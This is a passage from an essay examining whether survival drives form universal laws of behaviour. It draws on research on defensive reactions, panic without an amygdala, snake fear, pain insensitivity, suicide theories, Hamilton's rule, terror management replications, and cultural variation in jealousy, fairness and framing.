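Closely related species can respond to the same danger in opposite ways. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) tested two species of deer mice with an expanding dark shape that resembled an approaching predator. The species that lives in dense vegetation mostly ran, while the one from open fields briefly froze. That makes sense if running helps only when cover is nearby. *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traced the switch between freezing and flight within individual mice to a pathway from the cortex to the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions. It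 is therefore much safer to claim that defence changes as danger approaches than to claim which movement a given threat will produce.

### Panic without an amygdala

A woman known as SM has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a very rare condition that destroyed her amygdala on both sides of her brain. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that she had not felt terror since adolescence. Snakes, spiders, horror films, haunted houses and being held up at knifepoint didn't frighten her.

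Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked SM and two other women with the same kind of damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. All three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they described the feeling as completely new. Only 3 of 12 healthy participants panicked. If the six people who panicked had been picked at random from the 15, the chance that they included all three patients would have been about 4 per cent.

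The patients had shown no fear before the test, while many healthy participants began to sweat as they waited. The amygdala therefore seems to matter for anticipating a threat from outside, but people can panic without it when the threat is inside the body.

The high rate of panic suggests that the amygdala may even restrain this kind of fear. Three patients are too few to establish that, but research on mice suggests it too. In *The amygdala differentially regulates defensive behaviors evoked by CO2*, mice with a damaged amygdala froze less than healthy mice at 10 per cent carbon dioxide and began to jump frantically. Healthy mice jumped like this only at 20 per cent. The mice with a damaged amygdala didn't jump at the smell of a predator.

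In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues retested two of the patients, identical twins, with a drug that acts like adrenaline. It made both twins anxious, but only one panicked, compared with 4 of 15 healthy women. The other twin reported no breathlessness, while every healthy participant felt some. Neither twin noticed any change in her heartbeat or breathing at low doses that most healthy people could feel. This complicates the division between threats from outside and inside the body, because the amygdala may also help people detect changes in their own bodies. The study also shows that two people with the same genes and very similar brain damage can react differently to the same drug.

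### LeDoux and Panksepp on fear

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux helped work out how the amygdala controls defensive reactions, then spent years objecting when people called it the brain's "fear centre". LeDoux (2022) argues in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that mammals have inherited a defensive survival circuit that detects threats and organises responses to them. He defines fear as the conscious experience of being in danger, which he thinks the cortex assembles from memories, beliefs and signals from the body.

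On this view, a hiker who sees a snake freezes and feels afraid, but the fear doesn't cause the freezing. Information about the snake takes two routes. One leads to the amygdala and produces the freezing, and the other leads to the cortex and contributes to the fear. LeDoux's main evidence is that the amygdala's response and the conscious feeling can occur separately. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to see it, the amygdala and the body react, but the people report no fear. People with amygdala damage can still have emotional experiences.

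LeDoux also points out that people fear many things for which no predator-detecting circuit could have prepared them, such as losing a job. He concludes that fear, unlike danger, is not universal. Even bacteria move away from harmful chemicals, presumably without feeling anything. But he doesn't think animals inherited particular movements from bacteria. All organisms have to avoid harm, and whether they run, fly or swim to do so depends on their bodies.

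Jaak Panksepp thought the feelings were ancient as well. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, describes seven emotional systems in the deep, evolutionarily old parts of the mammalian brain, and writes their names in capitals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. His argument has four main steps:

1. Electrical stimulation of particular regions below the cortex produces organised emotional behaviour, and stimulating the matching regions in rats, cats and primates produces similar behaviour.
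2. Animals will work to turn some of this stimulation on and to avoid or escape the rest, so it acts as a reward or a punishment.
3. Humans who receive comparable stimulation report comparable feelings.
4. Young animals that have lost their neocortex, the brain's outer layer, still show the emotional behaviours, including play.

He inferred that the deep regions generate the feelings, and that the cortex elaborates and regulates them. The deep regions may instead only trigger feelings that arise in the cortex, but he considered this hypothesis "second best" because it adds an extra step.

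LeDoux would reply that the second and fourth steps concern behaviour, which can't by itself show whether an animal feels anything. Only humans can report their experiences, and the humans in the third step had a cortex. Panksepp answered that nobody has shown that rewards and punishments are typically unconscious in people, so it would be odd to assume that they are in rats. The commentary *The Affective Core of the Self* supports Panksepp and argues that LeDoux goes too far in requiring an abstract idea of oneself before an experience counts as an emotion.

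The amygdala patients' panic shows that conscious fear doesn't require an amygdala, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The fear could have arisen in the brainstem, as Panksepp's theory would allow, or in the patients' largely intact cortex as it interpreted alarming signals from the body.

Despite their disagreement, the two men both accept that mammals share circuits below the cortex that organise defensive behaviour. A psychologist can therefore test a law about freezing without deciding whether a rat is afraid. A law about the feeling of fear would be harder to defend, because LeDoux defines fear as something culture partly shapes. He also warns that the name of a category can create an illusion of understanding, which was the complaint against McDougall's instincts. The term "survival circuit" has the same weakness unless researchers can say which cells they mean and what those cells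 do.

### Snakes

Fear of snakes seems the most likely of our specific fears to be inborn, and Brown included wariness of snakes in his list of universals. Yet most rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories show little fear of snakes, while monkeys from the wild are terrified of them.

In experiments published around 1990, Susan Mineka and Michael Cook showed laboratory monkeys videos of another monkey reacting with terror. They had edited the tapes so that some monkeys saw it react to a toy snake and others saw the same reaction to flowers. The first group became afraid of snakes, but the second didn't become afraid of flowers. Monkeys therefore seem to be born with a readiness to learn a fear of snakes, rather than with the fear itself. Psychologists call this readiness preparedness.

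In a 2009 study by Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue, human babies between 7 and 18 months old looked longer at a film of a snake when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one. Films of other animals didn't have this effect. But the babies weren't especially wary of the snakes themselves, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used still pictures.

A baby may stare at something because it is frightening or because it is interesting. In later work, LoBue and colleagues measured babies' startle reactions and heart rates, and the results looked more like interest than fear. The evidence from adults has weakened too. Early experiments suggested that once people learn to associate pictures of snakes or spiders with an electric shock, their learned reaction is unusually slow to fade, but a 2018 review by Fredrik Åhs and colleagues found little consistent support for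 this.

The monkey experiments remain the strongest evidence, because both groups saw the same display of fear. But they used few animals, and a toy snake may differ from a flower in ways unrelated to evolution, such as looking more like an animal. Cook and Mineka partly addressed the second problem by comparing a toy crocodile with a toy rabbit, and again the monkeys learned to fear only the dangerous animal. So there is reasonable evidence that primates learn some fears more easily than others, but very little evidence that humans are born afraid of snakes.

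### People who feel no pain

A few people never feel pain, although it seems an even better candidate for a universal trait. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six children from three related families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain but could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure. Each had inherited two faulty copies of the gene SCN9A, which encodes a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need to send signals.

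The researchers first heard of the condition through a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof. The other six children had all bitten and injured their lips or tongues when they were small, and two had lost the tip of the tongue. Most had fractures that nobody noticed until they limped.

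These children knew that injuries were bad, and some learned to act as if they were in pain after a foud in football. But knowing that injuries were bad didn't protect them nearly as well as pain would have. Their injuries are good evidence that no general survival instinct takes over when a particular warning signal is missing.

These children are also the kind of exception that Pietroski and Rey's account requires. Someone who claims that injury hurts, other things being equal, can explain why it didn't hurt them, and a genetic test provides evidence independent of their behaviour. The claim that injury hurts every human being is still false, but the claim that it hurts people with working pain nerves is not empty, because researchers can identify those people without first seeing how they react to injury.

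### What stays constant

In all four systems, people differ less in how they detect the need or danger and first respond than in what they do next.

| System | Close to constant | Varies | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Rises steadily once osmolality passes a threshold | The threshold, the choice of drink and how soon thirst ends | People who lack thirst |
| Breathing | Increases as carbon dioxide rises | Whether the person becomes afraid | Congenital central hypoventilation syndrome |
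| Defence | Changes as a threat gets closer | What counts as a threat, and whether to freeze or flee | Amygdala damage |
| Pain | Follows injury and prompts withdrawal | How much pain people will put up with | Faults in SCN9A |

The evidence is uneven. The thirst trials measured a physical quantity and a response in the same people, but had only 167 participants. Most of the work on brain circuits comes from mice. The best argument that the basic mechanisms are nearly universal is that people who lack one are usually in serious danger without medical help, so natural selection should keep such people rare. This doesn't show that people always obey the urges these mechanisms produce, since some fast and some give up their lives for others. There is also no similar argument that a particular diet or a fear of snakes is nearly universal.

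Schaller (2007), in *Turning Garbage into Gold*, suggests that the universal part of more flexible reactions may be a general rule, such as one linking disgust to the judgement that something is poisonous. People everywhere would share the rule but learn from those around them what to apply it to. Durian, a strong-smelling fruit, is a treat in some cultures and disgusting in others, so no universal rule links durian itself to disgust.

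Such a rule could become impossible to refute, because if a man enjoys durian, one can always say he must have judged it safe. To avoid this, a researcher would have to find out what people believe about a food before watching how they react to it. Even then the rule would probably have exceptions, because plenty of people are disgusted by food they know is safe.

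## Why people sometimes act against their own survival

Survival drives are nearly universal, but people sometimes act against them, and some die by suicide. Whether "people act to stay alive" could still be a law depends on how common such exceptions are and whether anyone can predict them.

### Suicide rates around the world

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, about one in every 100 deaths that year. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (2025) reports in *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people, slightly below 9.0 in 2019. WHO (2026) has since released estimates through 2023.

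Suicide rates differ widely between countries, ranging in 2016 from under 5 per 100,000 to over 30, according to WHO's *Suicide in the world*. Between 2000 and 2021 they fell in every region except the Americas, where The Star's *One in 100 deaths worldwide linked to suicide* (2025) reports a rise of 17 per cent. Human genes can't have changed much in 20 years, so most of the change must come from people's circumstances or from how countries record deaths.

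The comparisons are rough. WHO made estimates for 183 countries, but only 86 have death records good enough to use directly. For the other 97, which account for about 61 per cent of suicides, WHO relies on statistical models. Some countries also treat suicidal behaviour as a crime, and officials may record a suicide as an accident or a death of undetermined intent.

Anthropologists' records suggest that suicide occurs in most societies and perhaps in all of them. *Testing two strategic models of suicidal behavior against the ethnographic record*, a thesis by Kristen Syme, found 476 passages about suicide, covering 53 of the 60 societies in a standard sample. The lack of passages about the other seven is weak evidence that suicide never happens there. A community of 500 people with the global average suicide rate would average one suicide about every 22 years, so an anthropologist who stayed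 for two years would probably not encounter one.

### Competing explanations

Natural selection should act against an inherited tendency to die before raising children, so evolutionary theorists have tried to explain why suicide is so widespread. A suicide usually has several causes, and evolutionary theories, which are about populations, cannot show why a particular person died.

The simplest explanation is that suicide is a malfunction under extreme distress and never had any evolutionary benefit. The psychologist Thomas Joiner and his colleagues have proposed a more specific version, which compares suicide to the self-sacrifice of worker ants and honeybees that die defending a colony of close relatives. Joiner suggests that modern human suicide is a "maladaptive or deranged version" of this behavior, according to Neuroscience News' *Ants and Honeybees May Provide Clues to Suicide in Humans*.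 He hopes animal research will identify the brain circuits involved.

Mental disorders raise the risk of suicide, as a malfunction theory predicts. But more than a billion people have a mental disorder, so even if everyone who died by suicide in 2021 had one, they would make up fewer than one in 1,000 of that group. The Star also reports that the number of people with mental disorders grew faster than the world's population between 2011 and 2021, while suicide rates slowly fell. Better treatment and prevention might explain the difference. Either way, a malfunction theory has to explain why suicide is so rare even among people in distress.

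A rival theory is that some nonfatal suicidal behaviour evolved as a credible signal of need. Anyone can exaggerate a request for help, so when a person really needs it, relatives whose interests conflict with hers may not believe her. A signal that puts her life at risk would be harder to fake. The theory is about how a tendency might have evolved, and it doesn't imply that people in distress are pretending or that an attempt is any less dangerous.

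Most suicidal behaviour is nonfatal, which fits the theory. WHO cites indications of more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide. Syme's passages supported many elements of the theory, especially among younger, healthy adults, and she and her colleagues later published the comparison as *Testing the bargaining vs. inclusive fitness models of suicidal behavior* (2015). In *Bargaining and interdependence*, Syme and Hagen apply the theory to conflicts between parents and their children in Chuuk, in the Pacific. *When Saying "Sorry" Isn't Enough* (2018) extends it to people who have seriously wronged others, whose suicidal behaviour might signal an apology. However, anthropologists are more likely to hear about cases that followed a public quarrel than cases that followed months of private despair, which could make the theory look better supported than it is.

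Some theorists have proposed that suicide could help a person's genes spread if they were unlikely to have more children and were using resources that their relatives needed. *Testing two strategic models of suicidal behavior against the ethnographic record* found only limited support for this idea and suggests that it might apply mainly to older adults in harsh regions. Suicidal people often believe that they are a burden, but Joiner treats this belief as a misperception, and despair makes it hard to judge how much other people would lose.

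Suicide may also be a by-product of two traits that evolved because they are useful in other ways. Pain, including emotional pain, drives animals to escape its cause. Humans also understand death and can foresee the results of actions they have never taken. This theory can explain why suicide is very rare among young children, who don't yet fully understand death, and why there is no convincing evidence of it in other animals.

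But almost every adult suffers severe emotional pain at some point, and very few die by suicide. The by-product theory therefore works only if something protects people, such as fear of death, attachment to others or religious belief. Unless researchers can measure that protection independently of suicide rates, the theory is compatible with any suicide rate.

In *Three evolutionary theories of suicide and their irrelevance for individual suicides*, Lester looked for elements of the signalling, apology and burden theories in suicide notes and rarely found them. This is evidence against the theories as explanations of people's reasons, though a tendency could have evolved without people knowing why they have it. This test does not apply to the malfunction and by-product theories, partly because they make fewer specific predictions.

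Long-term studies have found that about nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. A suicidal crisis is therefore often temporary, and the WHO says evidence-based measures can prevent suicide. This suggests that the usual motives for living can return, even in people who came close to death.

### Hamilton's rule

Self-sacrifice seems less puzzling once one asks what natural selection favours. Staying alive matters in evolution only because it usually helps an animal's genes to spread. They can spread through the animal's own offspring or through relatives who carry copies of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will become more common:

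rB > C

B is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and C is the number the helper loses. Relatedness, r, is the probability that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

Suppose a squirrel sees a hawk and gives an alarm call. The call sometimes gets her killed, so it costs her 0.3 offspring on average, but it allows her full sister to have one more. Then rB is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, which is greater than 0.3, so a gene for calling will spread. Counting the copies of the gene gives the same answer:

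| | Offspring | Chance that each one carries the gene | Copies of the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's loss | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.15 |
| Full sister's gain | 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Half-sister's gain | 1 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 0.125 |

Although warning a full sister shortens the caller's life on average, it leaves more copies of the caller's genes than staying silent would. Warning only a half-sister would leave fewer.

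An animal that dies loses all the offspring it might still have had. The rule therefore favours a fatal sacrifice only if the benefit to relatives is very large or the animal would have had few offspring anyway. Worker honeybees meet the second condition because they rarely reproduce.

Ko, Pick and colleagues (2020), in *Family Matters*, note that children in societies around the world can't produce as much food as they eat until they are about 15 to 22, whereas chimpanzees can from as early as five. Parents, older siblings and grandparents make up the difference. The paper also cites research which found that people are more willing to help closer relatives in life-threatening situations, both imagined and real.

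People don't have to calculate rB for this to work. Love for their children only needed to produce enough helpful behaviour, on average, among our ancestors. But the rule is little help in predicting what a particular man will do when his brother is trapped in a burning house, because nobody can measure the costs and benefits in advance. A researcher who estimates them afterwards could make the rule fit either a rescue or a refusal. Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, so it doesn't provide a law of individual behaviour to replace self-preservation.

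### Fasting, hunger strikes and dying for a group

People also resist survival drives for reasons that have little to do with relatives. Muslims who fast during Ramadan don't eat or drink from dawn to sunset, even though they still get hungry and thirsty. Islamic rules exempt people who are ill or travelling. The fast shows that people can delay satisfying a drive for the sake of a belief, but not that they value the belief more than their lives.

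Hunger strikers accept a risk of death. Ten Irish republican prisoners died in a 1981 hunger strike in Northern Ireland while campaigning for political prisoner status. Such people may still have a normal hunger drive. In an American experiment in the 1940s, men volunteered for a starvation diet to help researchers learn how to treat famine victims. Ko and colleagues describe how the men began to fantasise continually about food. The men still felt hunger normally while they pursued another aim.

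These exceptions count less against a hedged law than suicide does. Hunger strikers usually announce their demands at the start, which provides the independent evidence that Pietroski and Rey require. An observer still can't predict which prisoners will refuse food, or which will stop before they die.

Research on identity fusion examines why people say they would die for a group. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues use the term for a feeling of being one with a group. In one measure, people choose from pictures in which a small circle, representing themselves, and a large circle, representing the group, overlap to different degrees. "Fused" people choose the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one.

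In 2010 the researchers gave Spaniards a version of the trolley problem in which they could save other Spaniards by jumping in front of the trolley themselves. Fused participants were more likely to say they would jump. They also said they would jump for other Europeans, but not for Americans. A larger study in 2014 found a link in many nations between fusion and willingness to make extreme sacrifices for one's country. But when the researchers asked people which group they would be most inclined to die for, most chose a small group such as their family.

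Swann and his colleagues think both findings have the same explanation. People who believe members of their nation share important characteristics may come to regard them as family. In their experiments, drawing fused people's attention to shared characteristics made them more willing to endorse sacrifices for the country. If this is right, feelings that evolved among close relatives can extend to millions of strangers, even though rB would be far too small to justify dying for them.

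People can say they would jump in front of a trolley without risking anything, so these experiments can't establish how many would do it. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues came closer to real sacrifice by surveying 179 Libyan revolutionaries in 2011. Frontline fighters were more likely than people in supporting roles to feel closer to their battalion than to their own family. It is unclear whether fusion led people to the front line or shared danger created the fusion.

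### What people say motivates them

Ko and colleagues gave the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a survey of everyday motives, to 7,296 people in 27 societies. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I am motivated to protect myself from dangerous others" and "Caring for family members is important to me". People in every society rated caring for family and keeping a partner above finding a new partner. A *Corrigendum* (2021) fixed coding errors in the Spanish data, slightly changing some figures but not the conclusions.

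Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, extended the project to 15,915 people in 42 countries. These are the average scores for eight of the 11 scales, where 7 is the strongest agreement:

| Motive | 2016–2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a partner (people in relationships only) | 5.69 | 5.73 |
| Caring for family | 5.66 | 5.70 |
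| Caring for one's children (parents only) | 5.37 | 5.76 |
| Belonging to a group | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Status | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Self-protection | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| Avoiding disease | 4.02 | 4.61 |
| Finding a partner | 3.41 | 3.23 |

Self-protection ranked sixth among the 11 scales before the pandemic and fifth in 2020. The average score for family care was higher than the score for self-protection in all 42 countries, but the size of the gap varied. It was 1.89 points in Germany before the pandemic, but only 0.12 in Mexico.

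The self-protection items are about dangerous people, and someone who lives in a safe town may rarely think about them, just as someone who has eaten well rarely thinks about food. German participants may have scored low (3.59) because they felt safe, and Nigerian participants high (5.57) because they didn't. The scores therefore don't show that people everywhere value their families more than their own lives.

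The scores for avoiding disease support this interpretation. In the United States they rose from 4.05 before the pandemic to 5.13 during it, as one would expect if a survival motive becomes stronger when the threat is closer. The two American samples contained different people, however, so the pandemic may not explain the whole rise. In Spain and Russia, scores hardly changed.

Social pressure could also affect the answers, since few people want to say they don't care about their family. Ko and colleagues reply that participants were anonymous and that other methods gave similar results. When 3,214 adults ranked their goals instead of rating them, family and partners still came first. But those adults averaged 47 years old and came from a population interested in life coaching. Most of Ko and colleagues' defence also concerns the contrast between family and finding a partner. They accept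 that people can report what preoccupies them without knowing the deeper reasons.

The participants were also young, averaging 24 years old in the first wave and 29 in the second, and many were students or paid online workers, who are easy to recruit. The surveys are therefore good evidence that family matters a great deal to people like these in many countries, but only weak evidence of what anyone would do if they had to risk their own life to save a relative's.

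### Terror management theory

In the 1980s, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed that fear of death can influence people even when they are in no danger. As *Are we truly special and unique?* explains, their terror management theory starts from a conflict between an animal instinct for self-preservation and the knowledge that one will die. People cope with the resulting terror by believing in a culture that gives life meaning, and by feeling that they meet its standards. On this view, fear of death is a universal source of cultural belief. It could even help explain why people die for a nation, since the nation will outlive them.

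Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Some participants write about their own death. Others write about something neutral, such as watching television.
2. Everyone does an unrelated task, which creates a delay.
3. Everyone rates an essay that praises their country and another that criticises it, along with the writers.

Terror management theory predicts that people who have written about death will favour a patriotic essay and its writer more strongly than people who have not. Greenberg and colleagues reported this result among Americans in 1994.

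In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues tried to replicate the mortality salience effect in 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants. Critics often blame failed replications on a lack of expertise. To test this, some laboratories followed a procedure that the original researchers had helped to design, while others designed their own. The effect did not appear with either approach.

The overall difference between the two groups was 0.07 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had written about death would be more patriotic about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if writing about death made no difference.

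Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied in 2020 that the replicators hadn't followed their own plan. The three critics read the plan as requiring at least 40 participants in each group at each laboratory. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data to see how much such decisions mattered. They used Chatard's selection of only the seven large laboratories with expert advice. Their estimates of the effect ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, depending on which participants they included, and every interval included zero. The strictest selection kept only white, American-born participants who identified strongly with the United States. That left 225 people, about a tenth of the total and too few for a firm conclusion.

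Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried 45 different ways of selecting the data. Forty-three gave evidence against the effect, though some of it was weak. The other two favoured the effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7, and each used less than half of the data. With nearly all the participants included, the data were about ten times as likely if there was no effect as if every laboratory had the same positive effect. The defenders' complaint about the plan was reasonable, but addressing it does not produce good evidence for the effect.

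One experiment can't settle whether a theory tested in hundreds of studies is right. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 of those studies, depending on the analysis, and used several methods to correct for unpublished failures, which gave conflicting results. The review concludes that some of the studies reflect real effects but that many individual results may be spurious. It recommends that future researchers assume a correlation of 0.18, equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, which is five times the Many Labs 4 estimate. A critic's reanalysis, *R.I.P Terror Management* (Replication Index, 2025), found no effect after correction.

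The effect, if it exists, also seems to vary too much to be universal. *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias* (Otsubo and Yamaguchi, 2023) found that thinking about death did not change 895 Japanese adults' automatic associations with Japanese and Korean surnames. This was a different measure from the essays, but the result agrees with some earlier suggestions that East Asians don't respond to thoughts of death by defending their culture. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the response depends on which social norm people have in mind. The average effect in 64 comparisons was 0.34 before correction for bias and between −0.36 and 0.15 afterwards.

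*Registered Replication Report* (Rife and colleagues, 2025) tested the first step of the experiment with 3,447 people in 11 countries. Writing about death did bring death-related thoughts to mind, and more so immediately than after a delay. This is a problem for terror management theory, because its supporters had explained the need for a delay by supposing that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that these thoughts return later. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* argues that the theory's supporters can't ignore the contradiction.

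Researchers have not reliably found the effect on cultural beliefs that terror management theory predicts. The theory therefore gives little support to the idea that self-preservation is a universal law with far-reaching consequences. However, these findings don't show that people lack a fear of death, and the theory's failure wouldn't be evidence against self-preservation itself.

### Self-preservation as a strong default

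The claim that everyone always acts to stay alive is false, because hundreds of thousands of people a year do not. A version that allows exceptions is easier to defend for religious fasts and hunger strikes than for suicide, because researchers can often identify fasts and hunger strikes independently. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that individual risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance.

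The survival drive is more accurately described as a strong default. People normally act to stay alive, but severe distress, love for others or commitment to a cause can change what they do. This fits Schurz's reading of a hedge as a claim about what normally happens. Even in a country with a suicide rate of 30 per 100,000, 99.97 per cent of people don't die by suicide in a given year. The suicide rate understates the exceptions because it excludes people who die for others or take needless risks, but the default is clearly very strong.

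People's tendency to protect their own lives seems to exist in every country, but its strength varies. The highest national suicide rates in 2016 were at least six times the lowest, though these rates don't measure how much people in each country would risk for a relative or a cause. Because there is no single survival instinct to measure, researchers will probably find more precise regularities by studying hunger, pain, fear and attachment to other people separately.

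## How culture and wording change evolved tendencies

Evolved tendencies can differ between societies, although people often conclude from such differences that a tendency must be cultural rather than instinctive. Evolved tendencies may respond to local conditions, people may learn norms about when to act on them, and the wording of a choice can change what people think they are choosing.

### One system in different conditions

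Some water fleas grow a pointed helmet if the water contains chemicals from predators, while genetically identical fleas in safe water don't. The helmet depends on both the genes and the water, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two it comes from.

Biologists describe such cases with a reaction norm, which in the simplest case is a straight line:

trait = a + b × condition

For the fleas, the condition is the concentration of predator chemicals, a is the size of the helmet when there are none, and b is how much the helmet grows with each extra unit. If b is zero, the trait is the same everywhere. Otherwise, two groups with identical genes will differ whenever their conditions do. Societies can therefore have different averages and still share the same a and b, so a trait's form can be universal even if its size varies.

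In a study published in 2020, a team of anthropologists tested an idea of this kind for jealousy. They reasoned that infidelity harms a couple more where fathers invest heavily in their children, because an unfaithful wife may leave her husband raising another man's child and an unfaithful husband may take his help elsewhere. They therefore predicted that people would react more severely to infidelity in societies where fathers do more.

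The team surveyed 1,048 people in 11 populations. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza and the Himba, who herd livestock in Namibia. The others were Los Angeles, Okinawa and an online sample from urban India. Participants rated how bad it was for a married man or woman in their own society to have sex with, or become emotionally attached to, someone else. An anthropologist who knew each population scored how much fathers provided for their children and how much daily care they gave.

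People judged sexual infidelity more harshly where fathers invested more, as predicted. The evidence was clearer for unfaithful husbands than for unfaithful wives, since the range of plausible values for wives included no relationship. That fits better with the idea that women fear losing a father's help than with the idea that men fear raising another man's child. A person's population also predicted their ratings better than their sex did.

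Participants then chose whether a partner's sexual or emotional infidelity would upset them more. In nine of the 11 populations, more men than women chose sexual infidelity. The share of people who chose it varied widely between populations. Both sexes in Los Angeles found emotional infidelity more upsetting, whereas every Tsimane participant chose sexual infidelity. Several Tsimane women explained that a man who slept with another woman would stop caring for his children, who would then get sick. These women may have feared the same loss of support as women elsewhere, but took sexual rather than emotional infidelity as the sign of it.

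This is a plausible reaction norm for jealousy, but the study doesn't establish one. It covered only 11 populations, and fathers might invest more because strict norms against infidelity make them surer of their paternity. The ratings also measured how wrong people thought infidelity was, which is not quite the same as how jealous they would feel. Following people as their circumstances changed would give better evidence.

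Norenzayan, Schaller and Heine (2006), in *Evolution and Culture*, discuss a similar pattern in partner preferences. In a survey by the psychologist David Buss, women valued good financial prospects more than men did in virtually every culture, but the gap was twice as large in Nigeria as in Belgium. Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood later showed that such gaps were wider where women had less equality. Norenzayan and colleagues classify the preference as a functional universal and think the evolutionary and social explanations can both be right. They can, but a woman with few ways to earn a living has good reason to care about her husband's income whether or not she has an evolved preference for it. The finding that women value financial prospects more than men do across cultures is therefore weaker evidence of an evolved preference than it first appears.

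### Fair offers in 15 societies

Conditions can also affect behaviour through the norms that people learn from one another. The ultimatum game is a simple way to measure norms of fairness:

1. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money to divide with an anonymous partner.
2. The proposer offers the partner a share.
3. If the partner accepts, both keep their shares. If the partner refuses, neither gets anything.

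In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a partner a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the partner refuses. They play only once. If both cared only about money, the partner would accept any offer above zero, and the proposer would offer as little as possible. Students in industrialised countries usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and they often refuse offers below 20 per cent.

In a study published in 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game for stakes worth about a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Behaviour in every society differed from what would be expected of purely selfish players.

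Refusals varied just as much. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, although most were low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and some partners refused these offers. Accepting a large gift there creates a debt that the giver can call in later, so partners may have seen a generous offer as a burden.

The researchers ranked the societies by market integration, meaning how much people buy, sell and work for wages, and by how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with non-relatives, as in whale hunting. Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either scale, and the two rankings together explained much of the difference between societies. An individual's wealth, age or sex explained very little. People therefore seem to have followed a local norm rather than working out what was fair from their own experience of trade.

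A later project measured market integration more objectively, as the share of their food that people bought, and again found higher offers where integration was greater. It is still uncertain whether trade with strangers teaches people to treat them fairly or flourishes where people already do.

People's generosity in the game can also differ greatly from their generosity in daily life. The Hadza have sharing customs, yet they made fairly low offers and rejected many of them. The game is anonymous, whereas people in camp share in full view of others.

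### The disease problem

Players of an unfamiliar game have to decide what sort of situation it resembles. When Orma herders in Kenya played a related game, in which each person could contribute to a common pot, they recognised it as *harambee*, the custom of raising money for a village project such as a school. A game's name can also influence that decision. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported in 2004 that about two thirds of American students cooperated in a game when it was called the "Community Game", but only about a third did when the same game was called the "Wall Street Game".

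Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, from 1981, changes even less. A country expects a disease to kill 600 people and has to choose between two programmes. Half the participants read the first version and half read the second:

| Version | Certain option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is |
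| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die |

The two versions describe the same programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die. In the original experiment, 72 per cent chose the certain option when they read about lives saved, but only 22 per cent did when they read about deaths.

Prospect theory explains the reversal by a change of reference point. Someone who reads about lives saved starts from 600 deaths and counts each survivor as a gain. Someone who reads about deaths starts from none and counts each as a loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's later exponent of 0.88, and ignoring decision weights, the values are:

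| Version | Certain option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200⁰·⁸⁸ = 105.9 | ⅓ × 600⁰·⁸⁸ = 92.8 |
| Deaths | −λ × 400⁰·⁸⁸ = −194.9λ | −λ × ⅔ × 600⁰·⁸⁸ = −185.6λ |

The certain option is better in the first row and worse in the second. λ makes no difference here, as in any choice between losses alone. The disease problem is therefore evidence that wording can move the reference point, but not of loss aversion, although people often mention the two together.

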